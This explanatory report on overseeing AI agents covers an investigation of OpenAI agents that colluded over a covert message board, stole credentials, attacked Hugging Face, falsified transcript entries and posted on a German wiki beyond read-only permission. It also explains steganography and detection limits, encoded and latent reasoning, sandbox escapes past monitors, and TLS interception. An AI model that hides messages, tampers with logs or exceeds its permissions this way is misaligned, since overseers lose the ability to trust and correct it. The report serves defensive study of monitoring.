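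The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its commands, their results and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Even with this access, they nearly missed much of what had happened. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they tried to match messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, many of them new, selected by whether the agent had used the board. The investigators could then trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

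The investigators could therefore use the copy of the board both to see what the agents had told each other and to measure independently how much was missing from the transcripts. Without it, they could not have known how incomplete the first selection was.

The investigators could not see all of the agents' communication. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the package store, shared files through outside services and passed data through Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store, and METR judged that the outside channels carried only a small minority of the total. Many transcripts also had gaps, because sandboxes sometimes reset and lost their recent history. The investigators believed they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

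A typical transcript ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Using GPT-5.6 Sol was also awkward because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

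The terms of the investigation also drew criticism. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane-crash inquiry in which investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. METR concedes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its timeline also supports Wildeford's complaint about time. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which would have covered about a third of the activity and missed the tampering with transcripts, which came to light only on the third visit.

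### Keeping logs out of the agents' reach

Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, many of them wanted to change the record. They could open some logs inside their own sandboxes, and they often edited them. These edits did not affect the investigation, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. METR found no case of an agent altering an earlier entry in a transcript, but could not rule it out.

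Agents falsified some entries as they were made. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, record a false result for a command, or a command other than the one that ran. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of this kind, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since the altered transcripts came from OpenAI, but the two may be referring to different logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither account addresses the difference.

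An endpoint log should go immediately to a system that the agent cannot write to. This protects existing entries, but new ones may still be false if they rely on data from the agent's own machine. Investigators could check them against a second record made outside the sandbox, such as a network log of the servers the machine contacted.

Passwords for the logging system need the same protection. On 19 July, during the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They had also gained control of the machines that ran the package store a day before OpenAI copied the board for the investigators. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule it out.

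### Agent posts on a German wiki

In September, a group of independent researchers showed that agents had also been communicating on the public internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were answering research questions under a time limit, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Although they had permission only to read the web, they found a way to post. A list of the agents' communication channels based only on their intended permissions would have omitted the wiki.

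Anyone could read these messages, and the first person known to have noticed them was a volunteer. According to Simon Willison's summary of the timeline, a moderator removed the posts as spam on 2 June, two weeks before agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. Computers with OpenAI-related addresses first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the board and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, and has said that it was unrelated to Hugging Face.

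The wiki keeps a history of its pages, so the researchers could reconstruct much of what the moderator had deleted. They did not have access to the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds. By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this activity was unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

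### Changes to OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes and reduced their access to outside networks. Its larger change was to extend the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training runs and tests of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every model that has tools. OpenAI said in August that the system should notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff on duty cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

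The company was also drawing up rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such rules are directly relevant to what went wrong on 27 June. Responders recognised the message board that day but let the test continue, so better detection alone would not have changed their decision.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning can reveal channels that the overseer did not know to look for. In July, one agent that came across the board described it in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents", and a monitor reading that line would have learned of the channel. OpenAI says that its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is made in hindsight, but it is plausible because these agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. Monitoring may work less well on later models. Nolan reports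 that OpenAI's own tests of Astra, the model it was rolling out in early September, found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

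## Hidden and compressed messages

Anyone who had read the agents' message board could have learned of the attack on Hugging Face. Reading is not enough when agents hide coded messages in ordinary text. It also fails when a message isn't in a human language, even if nobody meant to conceal anything.

### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) gave the study of hidden messages its standard form. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden, who acts as the overseer, will carry their letters only if he can read them in full, and will put both prisoners in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

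The prisoners also worry that the warden might forge a letter, so he lets them add an authentication code, a string of bits that proves who wrote the letter. Simmons found that this code can also carry a hidden message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* restates the result in bits. Suppose a letter carries *m* bits of readable text and *r* bits of authentication. The sender can use *l* of the *r* bits for a hidden message, which leaves *r* − *l* bits for authentication and doesn't affect the readable text. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of producing a letter that passes. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for their plan, the forger's chance rises to one in 4,096, which they may be willing to accept. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, the warden would find it as hard to detect the hidden channel as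 to break the cipher behind the code.

The signature on an agent's message is a string of bits that no person reads, and an agent that signs its own messages may have some freedom in choosing those bits.

### The limit on any detector

The warden can also look for statistical signs. If he knows how prisoners usually write, he can ask whether a letter is a little unusual. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned this idea into a definition of security. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it. The relative entropy between the two, in bits, is a sum over all possible texts:

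D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is zero if two writers have the same probability of producing each text, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Cachin calls a scheme for hiding messages ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if ε is zero.

Suppose a message can be only one of two greetings. An ordinary agent uses each half the time, while an agent with something to hide uses the first 51% of the time and the second 49%. The relative entropy between the two distributions is 0.5 × log₂(0.50/0.51) + 0.5 × log₂(0.50/0.49), or about 0.0003 bits.

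A second measure, the total variation distance, leads directly to a limit on detection. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(x) and Q(x), which for the greetings is half of 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.01. Any detector that judges a text by itself amounts to a set A of texts that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the chance that an ordinary text falls in the set, and its detection rate is Q(A). The difference Q(A) − P(A) is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the texts in A. That sum is largest when A contains exactly the texts for which Q(x) is greater than P(x), and it then equals the total variation distance. Therefore:

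detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

If the distance is 0.01 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 2% of the texts that carry messages, however much computing power it has. If 100 of 10,000 texts carry one, the overseer can expect to catch at most two of them and to wrongly flag 99 of the others.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result linking the two measures, limits the distance to the square root of (ε × ln 2)/2, or about 0.01 for ε = 0.0003. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so a thousand messages like the greetings have a combined relative entropy of about 0.3 bits, which allows a distance of up to 0.32. An overseer who examined all thousand together might detect the sender up to a third of the time, still with a 1% false-alarm rate. This is a reason to keep records and analyse them in bulk. Bulk analysis does not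 help against a perfectly secure scheme, because each message has zero relative entropy and so the total is also zero.

### What a text is worth to its reader

To use Cachin's definition, the warden has to know how innocent people write. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that no overseer knows what innocent reasoning looks like for language models. To collect samples of innocent reasoning, someone would first have to know which samples contain hidden messages. Models also differ widely in how they normally reason. Some researchers ask another model whether a text looks suspicious, but a well-hidden message looks normal and odd wording can have harmless causes. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and nobody knows whether they were a code or a by-product of training.

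Researchers have shown that capable models can hide messages from a monitor when someone prompts or trains them to do so.

Anwar and colleagues start from the purpose of a hidden message. Prisoners hide an escape plan because they want to escape, so the plan should affect what its reader does. The test gives the same text to two models. The receiver is the agent that may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with the text and without it. The text's usable information for each model is the improvement in its best score:

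I = score with the text − score without it

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1.

In the earlier pump supplier example, an agent could leak its employer's customer list to the supplier's agent through the wording of polite questions. Suppose an auditor asks the supplier's agent and a sentinel to pick the real customers out of a list of names. Both score 50% by guessing. After reading the questions, the supplier's agent scores 90% and the sentinel 60%. They improved by 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. The auditor therefore has evidence of a hidden message without having decoded it.

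Because current models are poor at hiding messages, the experiments mostly simulated the problem. The same model acted as both sender and receiver. In one experiment, the researchers used a simple cipher to scramble a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning, and showed the scrambled version only to the sentinel. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the scrambling increased. When the sentinel was a much smaller model, the gap was negative at low levels of scrambling, because the smaller model benefited more from the reasoning than the receiver did.

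In another, they trained models to track coin flips using code words for heads and tails. A sentinel that had none of the code words left a normalised gap of 0.92, compared with 0.29 for one that had half of them. Sentinels did better and identified the code words more often when they had more time to reason about the text.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while planting a secret trigger in a program. The sentinel had to find the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models behave similarly. This is awkward for an overseer, since the model best able to read an agent's coded messages may be closely related to the agent. METR faced a version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in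 the Hugging Face investigation.

The measure can also separate a private code from a cue that any reader can notice. In a simulated loan office, the researchers trained a model to summarise applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without naming their nationality. An untrained model could predict the loan decision from the summary about as well as the trained one, at roughly 88%, so there was no positive gap. The summaries were still biased, so an overseer can't treat a gap of zero as a sign that a text is harmless.

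The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of task. In one test, the cipher scrambled words but left numbers unchanged. The auditor found almost no gap when asking the sentinel to solve the maths problem, but a large one when asking whether the model had mentioned being under evaluation. Similarly, the auditor in the pump example would have to think of asking about customers. A receiver could also do badly on purpose, or wait until after the test to use the information. Anwar and colleagues suggest running many tasks, one for each kind of harm the auditor fears, and keeping the sentinel's identity secret so that the receiver can't match its score.

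The auditor must also be able to replay the text to the receiver under controlled conditions. A provider can do this with its own models, but a manufacturer needs the supplier's cooperation to do it with a supplier's agent. A Codex operator can't give the sentinel the text at all, because the instructions between agents are encrypted. The method is therefore most useful to providers, at least for now.

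According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had reported checking its models for encoded reasoning by April 2026. Anthropic has another model reword the reasoning, trains one copy of a base model on the original and another on the reworded version, and compares their performance. If the copy trained on the original does better, the exact wording may have carried hidden information. But rewording can also remove legitimate reasoning steps, and some codes survive it, so the result is hard to interpret either way.

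### Formats that drift from human language

Agents may also stop using human language because something else is faster or works better. The best-known example is GibberLink, which the developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a London hackathon in February 2025. In their demonstration, an agent phones a hotel about a wedding and another agent answers. Once they establish that both are AI systems, they switch from spoken English to chirps.

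The chirps come from ggwave, an open-source program that divides a text into pieces of 4 bits and plays one of 16 tones for each. It sends 8 to 16 bytes a second, which is about as fast as a person speaking 150 words of English a minute, or about 15 characters a second. Press reports often repeated a claim that the chirps save about 80% of the time, but any large saving probably comes from not having to generate and recognise speech rather than from faster transmission. GibberLink is an easy case for an overseer because anyone with a clear recording and a copy of ggwave can recover the exact text.

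Drift during training is harder to undo, because there may be no original text to recover. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other over objects such as books and hats. When both kept learning from the bargaining, their messages diverged from English, because the training rewarded good deals but not grammatical sentences. The researchers prevented this by letting only one program learn and keeping the other fixed as a model of human language. Developers can therefore address drift, but only during training.

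Shorthand lies between these cases. *LLMLingua* (2023), by Jiang and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a program that removes the most predictable words from a prompt before a model reads it. The program can shorten prompts by a factor of up to 20 with little loss of performance, but the result is hard for a person to read. GPT-4 rebuilt the reasoning steps from a compressed sample, though such a reconstruction is still a guess. If the shorthand for "do not ship before Friday" is "ship Friday", a translator could easily restore the wrong instruction. An operator who uses a compression program should keep the original text, which requires only storage. No such text exists if the agents have developed the shorthand themselves.

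Models can also exchange the numbers they use internally, without turning them into words. When a model reads a text, it computes a large set of numbers for each token and keeps many of them in a cache. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form another model could use. It reported that this was about twice as fast as exchanging text and about 3 to 5% more accurate.

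A model's internal numbers can hold far more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. If a model represents the same token internally with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, that representation can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. No dictionary exists for translating these numbers into words. Pan and colleagues, in *LatentQA* (2024), trained a model to answer questions in English about internal states. An overseer can read the answers, but they are another model's interpretation, and there is no original text to check them against.

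For now, few agents can communicate this way, because whoever connects two models needs access to the internals of both. An operator can do it with models that run on its own hardware, and a provider can do it inside its own service. Agents from two companies that reach their models through an ordinary commercial interface can exchange only what that interface returns, which is mostly text. A rule against exchanging internal states would therefore apply to fairly few parties, though an outsider would have trouble checking whether a provider complied.

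### Reasoning without writing

The less a model needs to write down, the less an overseer can learn from its written reasoning. If an agent could work out a code without writing down the steps, the overseer might see only an innocent-looking message, with none of the traces that written work would leave.

In December 2026, AISI published results on how much models can do without written working. It tested them on maths problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes.

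Other estimates point to a sudden jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models and 43 sets of tasks, including maths, coding and general knowledge. For each model, it estimates how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it without writing out its reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, an increase that would have taken two to four years at the earlier pace. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks and few were hard enough to show its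 limit.

AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't measure how often they do this without being asked.

A further experiment tested whether a monitor could work without seeing a model's reasoning. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while the monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 adds that this was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and that it refused to try in 64% of the runs. Counting the refusals, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the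 most complicated series of actions. Overseers can therefore give a monitor more chances to detect an escape by using a sandbox that takes many steps to leave, even if the monitor never sees the reasoning.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In 96% of the runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Tests in which the agent knows about the monitor may therefore be a poor guide to what the monitor would find if the agent didn't know.

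Ordinary progress can make models harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models reason better without writing as they become better at predicting text, and that some changes in their design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and training on other models' text can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This can happen without any developer wanting it, which makes it difficult to prevent by agreement. The EU's code of practice asks developers to report on monitorability (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

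AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where harmful behaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their logs or weaken the company's monitoring, they still wrote about it openly in their reasoning. However, AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

### Limiting what a message can carry

An overseer who can't detect a hidden message can still limit its size. If a field in a message has 16 permitted values, the sender's choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A thousand such messages carry at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, however the sender encodes the information. This limit doesn't depend on knowing how innocent agents write or on reading their reasoning, so the advances that AISI measured don't weaken it.

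For the pump enquiry, the agent could pick one of 16 pumps from a list instead of writing to the supplier. A gateway would then write the message from that choice, because spaces, capital letters or extra fields in the agent's own version could carry information too. The gateway should also add any signature, because Simmons's result suggests that a signature made by the agent could carry more hidden bits than the choice of pump.

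The timing of a message can also carry information. If the agent can send its choice during any second of a given minute, the second it picks carries up to log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, which is more than the choice of pump carries. The gateway can remove this channel by holding every message until the end of the minute, though this adds a delay. If the agent can also choose between four suppliers, that choice adds another 2 bits, and the option of sending nothing adds a little more.

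Lampson described this kind of problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer lets someone else's program work on private data and wants to be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could hide information in the bill for its services. It could also send signals by opening and closing a shared file while a second program checked whether the file was in use, or by varying how hard it made the computer work. He proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into such channels, much as the gateway decides when to send the message.

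Closing every channel on a shared computer would make it very slow, so engineers had to decide how much leakage to accept. The US Department of Defense set thresholds for leakage, in bits per second, in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. The table shows how long it would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key at each threshold.

| Rate of the covert channel | View taken in the Orange Book | Leaked in a day | Time to leak a key |
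|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | Above this rate, the system should be able to record use of the channel where possible | 1,080 bytes | 43 minutes |
| 1 bit per second | Below this rate, acceptable in most settings | 10,800 bytes | 4 minutes |
| 100 bits per second | Above this rate, high | About 1 megabyte | 3 seconds |

The highest threshold was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The Orange Book said it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display it.

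An agent that sends one message with a 16-value field every four seconds stays at 1 bit per second, again leaving timing aside. But the table also shows why limiting speed is not enough. Although 500 bytes would hold only about 20 names from a customer list, 64 of these messages could carry an entire encryption key. Keeping the key where the agent can't read it is better protection.

Total leakage also grows with the number of agents. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had leaked 1 bit per second, together they would have leaked about 13 megabytes a day. An operator with many agents therefore needs a limit on the total data leaving its network as well as on each channel.

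Fixed fields suit routine business such as price enquiries, orders and bookings, but not a coding agent that has to explain an unfamiliar fault to a sub-agent, because nobody can list the useful explanations in advance. For free text, an overseer can have another model reword each message, which may destroy a code that depends on exact wording. Postal censors tried this in the twentieth century. When one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording was a code.

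Anwar and colleagues tested a more promising kind of rewording. They trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning so that the sentinel could use it as well as the receiver could, with a penalty whenever the rewriting changed the receiver's answer. The gap between the sentinel and the receiver almost disappeared, mainly because the sentinel could now interpret the text. The model had in effect translated the code into text that an overseer could read and the receiver could still use. But it was trained on one known code in a very simple task, where the correct answer was always available for training.

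## Decrypting traffic in transit

A gateway can limit what an agent sends only if it can read the agent's requests, which TLS is designed to prevent. Companies that inspect their employees' web traffic have long faced this obstacle, and many use TLS interception, in which a device or program between the two endpoints decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic. The network owner gets the plaintext without the website's help. But the security of every connection then depends on the intercepting device, and researchers have found that many of these devices secure connections poorly. Developers have now built the same technology into sandboxes for coding agents.

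### The substitute certificate

Suppose the manufacturer wants to check what its sub-agent sends to the pump supplier's website. It sets up a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the laptop and the internet. Interception then works as follows:

1. The manufacturer creates its own certificate authority. It adds the authority's certificate, called a root certificate, to the list that the laptop trusts, and gives the proxy the matching private key.
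2. The laptop asks for a TLS connection to the supplier's site, and the proxy answers in the supplier's place.
3. The proxy makes a substitute certificate in the supplier's name and signs it with the private key. The laptop recognises the signature and accepts the certificate.
4. The proxy opens a second TLS connection, to the real supplier.
5. The proxy decrypts each message that arrives on one connection, inspects it, and encrypts it again for the other. It can also alter or block the message.

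This is the attack that certificates are supposed to prevent, carried out with the permission of the computer's owner. The laptop never receives the supplier's real certificate. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT), points out that the laptop can verify only its own connection to the proxy. If an impostor poses as the supplier and the proxy fails to detect it, the laptop still reports a secure connection, and the agent sends its password to the impostor. The laptop also can't check whether the proxy is using a weak cipher on its connection to the supplier.

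### How common interception was, and what it did to security

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) measured interception from the website's side. A TLS connection opens with a message listing the ciphers and optional features that the client supports, and the web request that follows names the browser. Each browser has a characteristic list, so if the request names Firefox but the opening message is one that Firefox never sends, a proxy has probably replaced the connection. One easy sign was Heartbeat, an optional feature that none of the four main browsers had ever supported but that 82% of the intercepted connections offered. The method misses any proxy that copies the browser's list exactly.

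The researchers applied this test to nearly 8 billion connections at three places. They also graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with the security the user's browser would have provided without interception. The last three columns of the table show shares of the intercepted connections, and most connections counted as severely broken are also counted as less secure.

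| Where the researchers measured | Intercepted | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update servers for Firefox, February 2016 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Popular shopping sites, August and September 2015 | 6.2% | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, May 2016 (US networks only) | 10.9% | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

An attacker on the network path could decrypt a severely broken connection. Multiplying the share of connections that were intercepted by the share of those that were severely broken gives between 1 and 2% of all connections at each place.

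The paper's introduction gives higher figures for connections made less secure: 97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare. The lower figures are more reliable, because the paper's breakdown by grade adds up to them and Durumeric and colleagues also used them in their slides.

Earlier studies had found that proxies intercepted only 0.2 to 0.4% of connections. Of the new rates, Cloudflare's is the least certain. The first count there was 31%, probably inflated by the many automated programs that pretend to be browsers, so the researchers kept only large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users. Firefox's rate was low partly because it keeps its own list of trusted authorities, which some antivirus products did not alter. All the Firefox versions in the study already had the top grade, so interception could not raise it.

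The results were worse for devices on company networks. At the shopping sites, 62% of the connections that passed through such a device were less secure, and 58% were severely broken.

To find out why, the researchers tested the products and graded their security. An A meant security equal to a modern browser's, a B meant imperfect settings but no known attack, a C meant the product was open to a known attack, and an F meant that someone on the network path could decrypt the traffic. Of 12 network devices, one got an A, six a C and five an F. Of 20 antivirus and parental-control products, two got an A, eight a C and ten an F. The three products with an A all copied the browser's choice of ciphers. Microsoft's gateway didn't check certificates at all.

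These grades apply to the default settings. A careful administrator could have improved some of them, but the products made this difficult. Cisco's device, for example, let administrators choose ciphers only by typing into an undocumented text box with no list of options. When the researchers reported the flaws, some companies fixed them, many did not reply, and several answered that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility.

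Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017) argued that interception can be acceptable in an organisation if the product is good and employees can still reach the same websites directly, for instance on their own phones. It rejected interception by governments outright. A law that required companies to intercept their agents' traffic would fall between these cases. The agent has no privacy to lose, but its traffic contains information about customers and suppliers who never agreed to the inspection.

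### Superfish and the US-CERT alert

Interception depends on keeping the proxy's private key secret. In 2015, researchers found that Lenovo had been selling laptops with a program called Superfish, which intercepted encrypted web traffic to choose advertisements. Team Poppyseed's *TLS Interception and SSL Inspection* explains that Superfish had to sign substitute certificates on the laptop, so the private key was stored there, and every laptop had the same one. The researcher Robert Graham cracked the password protecting the key, which was "komodia", the name of the company that made the interception tool. Anyone with the key could impersonate any website to any of these laptops, for example over a café's wireless network.

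PrivDog, another advertising program of the time, did not check a website's certificate before replacing it with one that the browser trusted. An attacker could therefore impersonate a website using a self-signed certificate, without stealing a key.

The Superfish flaw is not difficult to avoid. According to *Common pitfalls of breaking up HTTPS connections* (2022), each installation should generate its own certificate authority, and only an administrator should be able to read its private key.

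US-CERT issued its alert in March 2017, soon after Durumeric and colleagues published their results. It advised organisations to weigh the benefits of intercepting traffic against the risks, and to test their interception products with badssl.com, a website that offers deliberately faulty certificates. If a computer refuses one of these certificates over a direct connection, it should also refuse it when connecting through the product. Any operator can run this test in a few minutes, including from inside an agent's sandbox.

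### Later tests of interception products

Products for companies were still poor a year later. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) tested 13 of them between July 2017 and March 2018. Four did not check certificates by default. One of these, WebTitan, had received an F in the earlier study for the same reason. Three products, like Superfish, came with a key that was identical in every copy. A customer could extract the key from one copy and use it to impersonate websites to other customers' employees. In seven products, any program running on the device could read the private key.

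A more recent test had better results. In 2022, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone presented faulty or unusual certificates to two antivirus products and two free proxies, Mitmproxy and Squid (*On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, 2024). Both proxies refused certificates from unknown authorities and certificates that were not yet valid. None of the four products accepted every certificate.

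They were worse at noticing revoked certificates, which an authority has cancelled, for example because someone stole the website's key. Only ESET's antivirus rejected one, and it stopped doing so when the researchers changed the web server's software. Kaspersky's antivirus often displayed a warning and let the user continue. A warning may be adequate for a person at a screen, but nobody is there to read it when an agent runs overnight.

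Products have therefore improved if these four are typical, but they may not be, because the test did not include the large office devices that did worst in 2017 and 2018. Measurements of how common interception is are also old. Cloudflare later released detection software and a public dashboard, which it describes in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, but researchers still rely on the earlier rates. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), for example, quotes the 2017 range of 4 to 10%. The paper also describes its own proxy, which runs on the user's computer and follows the 2017 recommendations on ciphers and certificate checks. This shows that interception can be done carefully, though somebody has to keep the proxy up to date.

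### The dispute over TLS 1.3

Banks and other large companies often used a different method, passive decryption, to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. In one common form of the older TLS 1.2, the client chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. Anyone with the server's private key could recover that secret and read the whole conversation, even from a recording. Companies therefore gave their servers' private keys to monitoring devices, which decrypted a copy of the traffic. The client still connected directly to the real server and could check its certificate.

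TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed this form of key exchange. The two sides now agree on a key as computers A and B did with the numbers 5 and 23. They normally choose new secret numbers for each connection and discard them afterwards. The server's private key only proves the server's identity. This gives connections forward secrecy, so a copy of the private key no longer lets the bank's monitoring device read them.

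The companies had practical reasons to object. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024) explains that many of them detect intrusions, trace faults and watch for fraud with a few devices that read all internal traffic. Some also have to show regulators that they monitor this traffic. They could keep the outdated TLS 1.2, or adopt TLS 1.3 and find another way to read the traffic.

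One proposal was to let servers reuse their secret numbers. In the earlier example, B's secret was 15, and A sent the number 8 unencrypted. If B used 15 for every connection and gave a copy to the monitor, the monitor could raise 8 to the power 15 and take the remainder after dividing by 23 to get the shared key, 2. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) lists a draft standard for this, a second draft that would have let the client and server negotiate whether a monitor could decrypt their traffic, and a counter-proposal that clients should reject reused numbers.

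The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standard, did not adopt either form of access. Stanger (2026), in the US National Security Agency presentation *TLS 1.3 & Post-Quantum Cryptography*, describes the IETF's TLS group as resisting such accommodations and mentions reused keys and the larger attack surface. Opponents had a strong case. A copied key is worth stealing because it decrypts many conversations, and a client can't easily tell whether the server has shared it. A protocol also can't ensure that only a bank uses the feature, and only on its own network, so a government could order a website to turn it on.

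In 2018, ETSI, a European standards body, published its own variant of TLS 1.3 that let servers reuse keys. EFF responded with the article *ETS Isn't TLS and You Shouldn't Use It*. The variant's name was part of the dispute because it lacked the protection for past messages that people expected from TLS 1.3.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then looked for ways to monitor traffic without changing the standard. Its final guide, by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), has co-authors from JPMorgan Chase, U.S. Bank and several companies that sell monitoring products. The project demonstrated three methods:

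- Servers reuse a secret number for a limited period, and a central system shares it with the monitor.
- Software on the server sends the monitor the key for each connection.
- A device in the middle decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, which is ordinary interception.

These methods carry different risks. If a server reuses a secret number for a day, a thief who steals it can read that day's traffic to the server. The key for a single connection decrypts only that connection, but a company that archives such keys is running a small key escrow system, and the archive would be as valuable to a thief as the traffic itself.

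NIST's guide addresses much of the companies' complaint, but it covers only application servers in data centres that a company controls, according to *Now Available*, NIST's announcement of the final version. A company can't install software on a supplier's server, but both ends of a TLS connection hold the key, so the company can get it from its own computer. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) proposes a passive method that decrypts only selected connections.

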